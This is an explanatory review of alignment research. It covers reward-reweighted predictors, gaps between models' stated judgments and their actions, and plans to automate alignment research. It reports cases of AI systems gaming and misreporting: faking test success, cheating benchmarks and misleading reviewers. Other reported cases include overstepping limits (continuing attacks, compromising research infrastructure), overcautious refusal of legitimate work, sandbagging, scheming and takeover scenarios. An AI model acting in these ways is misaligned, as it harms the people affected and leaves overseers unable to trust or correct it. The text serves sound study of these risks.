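
### Christiano's advice about unsupervised learning

In 2015 many AI researchers expected alignment to become much easier through progress in unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels or scores. They hoped machines would discover the same concepts people use, and so be able to understand and carry out instructions given in ordinary language.

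In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, Christiano called this a very reasonable hypothesis but advised researchers not to count on it. He advised them to assume only that developers can train systems to do well on tasks where someone can score the results, and to treat future unsupervised learning as very good prediction.

Christiano's example is a system that learns from human labels which pictures contain people. A better system would also copy the labellers' mistakes, so the example anticipates the human simulator. Christiano would not assume without evidence that an unsupervised system would learn the truth instead, and he would be even less willing to assume it for a concept like "good".

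He was right about the technique. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, and developers get most of the useful behaviour by training it further, an option he had listed. But the hope about shared concepts has also held up well. Models now usually understand instructions given in plain language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can reproduce people's overall responses to classic moral dilemmas, although the models tend to be more rigid.

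*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that suggest this understanding comes from pretraining, when the models studied developed a broad grasp of morality. Later training added the decision whether to refuse a request, and that decision drew on only a narrow part of the models' moral understanding, the part concerned with harm.

The researchers of 2015 therefore seem to have been largely right that machines would understand instructions, but too optimistic about how reliably machines would carry them out as intended. Christiano's advice about what to rely on for control has held up. He also said that better unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic, so the progress since then doesn't contradict him.

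### Does reward leave a predictor behind?

If a language model were still a predictor after reinforcement learning, people could reason about it by asking whose text it is continuing. How far this works depends on how strongly the reward counts. Suppose developers train for reward r and subtract β times the KL divergence from the original predictor. If p(x) is the predictor's probability for response x, the best possible result of this training gives x a probability proportional to

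p(x) × e^(r(x)/β).

The trained model is then the predictor with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose a program has failed its tests, and the predictor gives an honest report a 99% chance and a faked success a 1% chance. The faked success earns a reward of 1 and the honest report earns 0.

| β, the weight on staying close to the predictor | Chance of a faked report |
|---|---|
| no training on reward | 1% |
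| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |

Asking what a typical author would write predicts the model's behaviour well when β = 1 but very badly when β = 0.1, although the formula is the same and the model still can't do anything to which the predictor assigned zero probability.

Reblitz-Richardson provides some evidence from a real model by measuring, after successive stages of training, how often OLMo-3 does something it has judged to be wrong. This tendency was already present after the model had learned from example answers. Training on people's preferences between answers did not increase it, and reinforcement learning increased it only slightly. The small increase is consistent with sharpening, where a model becomes more confident in the choices it already favoured. In this case, reward seems to have left the earlier model mostly intact. But OLMo-3 has only 7 billion parameters and the test used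 short multiple-choice situations, so the result may not apply to larger models trained on long tasks.

### What models say and what they do

Many alignment tests consist of questions for a model, and their results matter for agents only if the model's answers match its behavior. Several recent studies have compared the two.

Models' stated values are a poor match for their choices even when they only give advice. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten leading models a standard questionnaire about values and then 3,000 situations, based on Reddit posts, in which someone asks for advice. The correlation between the values the models reported and the values behind their choices was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 none. For the 55 human participants, it was 0.4. Models are not much worse than people in this respect, but we don't usually rely on a questionnaire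 to judge whether a person is safe to employ. The models' choices were almost identical across companies, so they seem to have stable values of some kind, which the questionnaire largely failed to detect.

Reblitz-Richardson tested OLMo-3 both as a judge of a situation and as a participant in it. In one situation, a hospital's average emergency wait was 38 minutes, and the hospital would receive a bonus if the average were below 30. The bonus would pay for three jobs, including that of Dana, who enters the figure. OLMo-3 judged that Dana should enter 38. When it had to act as Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

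Across the situations that passed the study's screening, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong about one time in five. Part of this gap between judgment and action could arise simply because the model reasoned before it judged but had to act by replying with a single letter. However, the gap was smaller when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure, such as the bonus, and kept everything else the same, so pressure accounts for some of it.

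Whether a model has this gap depends on its training after pretraining. Meta and the research institute Ai2 started from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 network. Meta's finished model acted against its own judgment under pressure, while the test detected no gap in Ai2's. This is encouraging because later training is much cheaper to change than pretraining.

Reasoning about the stakes before acting also brought both models that had a gap closer to their own judgment, and did so more than an equally long but unrelated exercise. But the reasoning favoured whatever rule the situation stated. OLMo-3 moved towards a written rule even when following it would harm someone who wasn't present.

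The gap seems to be larger in longer and more realistic tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that it widens sharply once models act as autonomous agents, and that models that score well on moral judgment can act destructively when their goals conflict. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same pattern in their replays of the July 2026 incident. Six of the seven models they compared frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was being tested.

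Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. In 3 of 25 runs, it continued even though its own notes included an instruction not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they can't test this without knowing how Anthropic trained the model.

When the testers asked only whether the maintainer was a real person, they found clear evidence of a gap between words and actions in three models instead of six. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people ask the question.

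A model's clean record can also be misleading. In a wider set of 100 simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason it wrote down in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, not that the attack would be wrong. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead.

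In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for sabotage by four leading models working as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed cases. They did find a different fault in two Claude models, which often refused to take part in some of the work.

The studies suggest that a language-model agent has at least the alignment problem of whatever training shaped its actions. The understanding it gained as a predictor helps only if something makes the agent use it. Christiano's loop does this in principle, because it queries the model before every action and follows the answer. Mythos 5 often showed better judgment about the attack when questioned than while working, so a program that queried it before each action would probably have stopped some of its attacks.

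It would have missed many others. Mythos 5 did not call the attack harmful and outside its task more than half the time until the testers had added about four pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person. The further it had got with the task, the more likely it was to answer that the maintainer was simulated. A fresh copy of the model that had not worked on the attack might answer better, but if it relied on the working copy's summary of the situation, it could make the same mistake.

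## From an aligned AI researcher to aligned stronger systems

Unlike the constructions so far, which people designed, another plan leaves the design to AI. Developers would only need to align an AI that can do alignment research, because it could then work out how to align its successors. OpenAI and Anthropic are pursuing versions of this plan. It is the least specific of the reductions, since nobody has to specify the method in advance.

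### From bootstrapping to superalignment

In *The steering problem*, Christiano calls this idea bootstrapping. Once machines are much smarter, faster or more numerous than people, people could delegate the steering problem to them. Before that, a weak solution may be enough, as long as it gets machines to do some useful work that people couldn't have done alone. People would use that work to find a stronger solution, then repeat the process. At each step, they and their machines only have to steer machines somewhat more capable than themselves, so a method can be valuable even if it would never work on a superintelligence.

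Christiano also warned about delegating to agents that work only for reward. Without further precautions, such an agent does good work only where its employer can verify the quality.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to pursue bootstrapping, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and set a deadline of mid-2027. Leike explained the plan in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, when both leaders left, and Leike moved to Anthropic.

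OpenAI still has much the same aim. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that this "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". By mid-August 2026, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every workday of their own. But people still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned.

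Anthropic gives a similar reason for its own work. It says that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI begins to build itself, because safety research needs to keep pace.

### The argument in four premises

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a series of agents. Agent 0 and human researchers look for ways to align Agent 1, then estimate

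P(Agent 1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If this probability is high enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to align and assess Agent 2, and so on. Christiano's cycle of overseers has the same shape, but its agents help to train their successors by a fixed method, whereas these agents may invent new ones.

The argument has four premises:

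- The first agent is aligned well enough to do honest research.
- People can check its research, or have good reason to trust it.
- Each generation can align the next.
- Alignment research keeps pace with capability.

The risk of scheming accumulates over generations of agents. If each assessment leaves a 5% chance that the next agent is scheming, the chance that none of ten agents is scheming is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Raising that to 95% would require each assessment to leave a risk of only about 0.5%. A later agent might discover an earlier mistake, but it would have no reason to report it if it were scheming itself.

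Even the first premise is in some doubt. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A company can get useful work from such agents under close supervision, but it couldn't sensibly let them decide whether their successors are safe.

### Which research people can check

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorted research by how people evaluate it:

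| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "number go up" | they measure a score | making a model lie less often on a benchmark |
| normal science | they test predictions, repeat experiments and check the mathematics | finding out whether training against bad intentions in a model's reasoning removes its cheating or only hides it |
| conceptual research | they think and argue about it | judging whether a safety case covers all the important dangers |

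People have been good at evaluating normal science and much worse at evaluating conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science. Experiments on AI models are also fast, and researchers can look inside a model far more easily than inside a brain.

Code and proofs are even easier to check, because a programmer can run a program to see whether it works and a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. But alignment research usually also needs a judgment that neither method can provide. For example, even if the proof of Bengio's safety bound is flawless, the bound is useful only if dangerous predictors are as rare as he hopes. Similarly, if an experiment shows that a probe detects lies in a small model trained to deceive, somebody still has to decide what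 that implies about a larger model that learned to deceive by itself.

Scientists in other fields make bad judgments too, but later experiments often correct them. Physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible aether, until the Michelson-Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers can't safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and see what happens.

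Even the top row of the table depends on the bottom one, because someone has to decide whether a benchmark measures honesty. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) therefore groups benchmark design with conceptual research, although the people who run the experiments currently usually design the benchmarks too.

### AI systems that do alignment research

The first large experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from the labels of a weaker and less accurate one. This imitates the situation of people who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. The score is

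(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy),

where the best accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% and the best is 80%, a student that gets 75% scores 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached 0.23. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran experiments in parallel and shared their findings. The copies reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods scored 0.93 and builds on contrast-consistent search, the label-free probe that did badly in earlier tests of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

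Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on other data, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but that the second-best method worsened performance on code. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system and found no significant improvement. They tried only one idea and suspect that they applied it badly. Still, the agents seem to be good at exploiting peculiarities of the models and data they work with, which other models and data may not share.

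A second experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train small models out of each one. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents found a better method on all seven problems for which people submitted ideas, taking 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

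The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scores. If the scores of 150 equally good methods vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will look about 5 points better than it is. But chance doesn't explain the whole result, because for all ten problems the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

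The last part of the study comes closest to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on an index of general capability (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

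This result is striking for so little data and gives the third premise some support. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit that measured the result was the one Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve. People had also chosen the ten problems and the auditing tool, so Sonnet 5 never had to decide what alignment required.

### Cheating and withheld effort

The agents in both experiments tried to cheat. In the first, they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some found the right answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, where the student had to learn from its teacher which programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

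Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it used training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals (a few attempts did more than one of these). The study reports no methods from these attempts. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about agents that try hard to hide their cheating.

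Cheating also seems to become more common as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. An unsolved alignment problem may also be impossible, and nobody can tell in advance whether it is.

Withheld effort is harder to notice, because nobody knows how good the work could have been. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study finding that automated researchers can subtly "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. This is evidence that they can sandbag, but not that they tend to, and Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage in their simulated AI lab. Using more agents may not help, since Anthropic found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

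### Carlsmith's case for the plan

Carlsmith starts from the premise that human researchers are few and slow. If AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on people, there won't be enough time to make the new systems safe. He therefore wants an AI that safely does every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts.

He argues that building an aligned AI researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the aligned researcher, and the AI researchers would then speed up the rest of the work. There may also be situations in which people could build the aligned researcher but could never get to superintelligence without its help.

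The AI only has to match human experts, so people don't yet have to evaluate superhuman work. Carlsmith would begin with research that experiments can check and use much of it to improve ways of checking other kinds of research. Researchers could, for example, keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the AI's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate or other AI assistance helps people find them.

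He adds that companies also need to evaluate AI's work in medicine and business, so they have commercial reasons to solve much of this problem. If the plan fails, the research may at least produce evidence of danger that persuades people to slow down. He thinks there is "a real shot" at success, but that scheming, poor evaluation, or too little time and money could each plausibly ruin the plan.

In an online discussion, Carlsmith restates the objection that an AI trained to win long-term approval will do work that looks good until it can take over and secure the approval by force. Developers can't penalize a real takeover in training, because afterwards nobody would be able to apply the penalty. They could penalize attempted takeovers in simulations, but models increasingly recognize simulations.

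### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is scheming, because well-meaning agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that the next agent is safe.

One reason is that training rewards research that reviewers approve of. Suppose reviewers catch 90 of every 100 flaws. Training against their verdicts may remove those 90 and leave the 10 they miss. The reviewers then find nothing wrong, just as if there were no flaws. The remaining mistakes may also be ones no person would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

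An assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is right. Suppose the odds that the next agent is scheming start out even, and ten papers each double the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models form their goals, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers are worthless, the risk is

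0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 5%,

or about fifty times as high. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and similar methods don't yet deal with this, because they were built to check chains of deduction more than to combine uncertain and overlapping evidence.

Human researchers also share assumptions and overlook mistakes, so the plan only has to work better than relying on them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that comparison but expect AI errors to be harder to spot and more numerous, since agents can write far more than people have time to review. This seems plausible, though they offer no measurements.

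The two sides agree on much of what to do next. Both Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. propose tests on problems that only experts can judge, and on finished research too recent for the model to have learned about. Like the tests of ELK methods, these tests could show that a way of checking fails, but not that it works on questions no expert can answer.

### Keeping pace

Slow feedback is a separate difficulty. In the second experiment, training took about 30 minutes, so five agents could try roughly 150 methods in two days. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous behaviour to appear only in tasks that last for days. If each trial took three days, the same five agents would need 90 days for 150 trials. More agents could shorten this, but they would need more computing power. Capability researchers often get quicker feedback, so alignment could improve and still fall behind capabilities.

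OpenAI acknowledges that it can't assume alignment will keep pace with AI progress. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He thinks progress could continue at its present speed until AI is improving itself, and worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, objects that automation necessarily reduces human oversight, until people only read what AIs report about their own experiments. Responding to a similar worry, Carlsmith says that automated researchers can work without waiting for people, who review the results and step in when something looks wrong. People would stay involved, but they could still review only a small part of the work. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*,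 would instead train AI specifically to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They consider this safer and easier to achieve than self-improvement. Collaboration would probably be slower once AIs no longer needed human help, so competition could push companies to abandon it.

### Whether the premise contains the conclusion

If it takes little work to turn a solution to one alignment problem into a solution to another, the first problem can't be much easier than the second. Here the conversion may take more research than people could do in centuries, so an aligned AI researcher could be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. But nobody can examine the conversion in advance, and Carlsmith accepts that human-level research might not be enough, however much of it is done.

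Starting with an aligned AI researcher assumes more if people have to trust its research than if they can check it. If they can check all of it, the researcher can lack good values as long as supervision keeps it from doing harm or withholding its best work. If they have to trust the research, the researcher must be honest about questions that nobody can settle, and building such an AI would already solve much of the alignment problem. For this reason, Bengio objects to letting untrusted models design their successors.

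Carlsmith proposes relying on research that people can check until they have an AI they can trust to do the rest. He argues that this isn't circular, because people could build an AI physicist without first doing a lot of physics themselves. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher will not require a major conceptual advance.

The analogy is only partly reassuring. Experiments can show whether an AI physicist is any good, but deciding to trust an AI alignment researcher requires a safety case. Carlsmith agrees that making this case is partly conceptual work, which people would have to do before they had an AI they could trust to help. The experiments of 2026 don't show how hard that work will be, because in each of them people had already decided what counted as success and the agents only had to achieve it.
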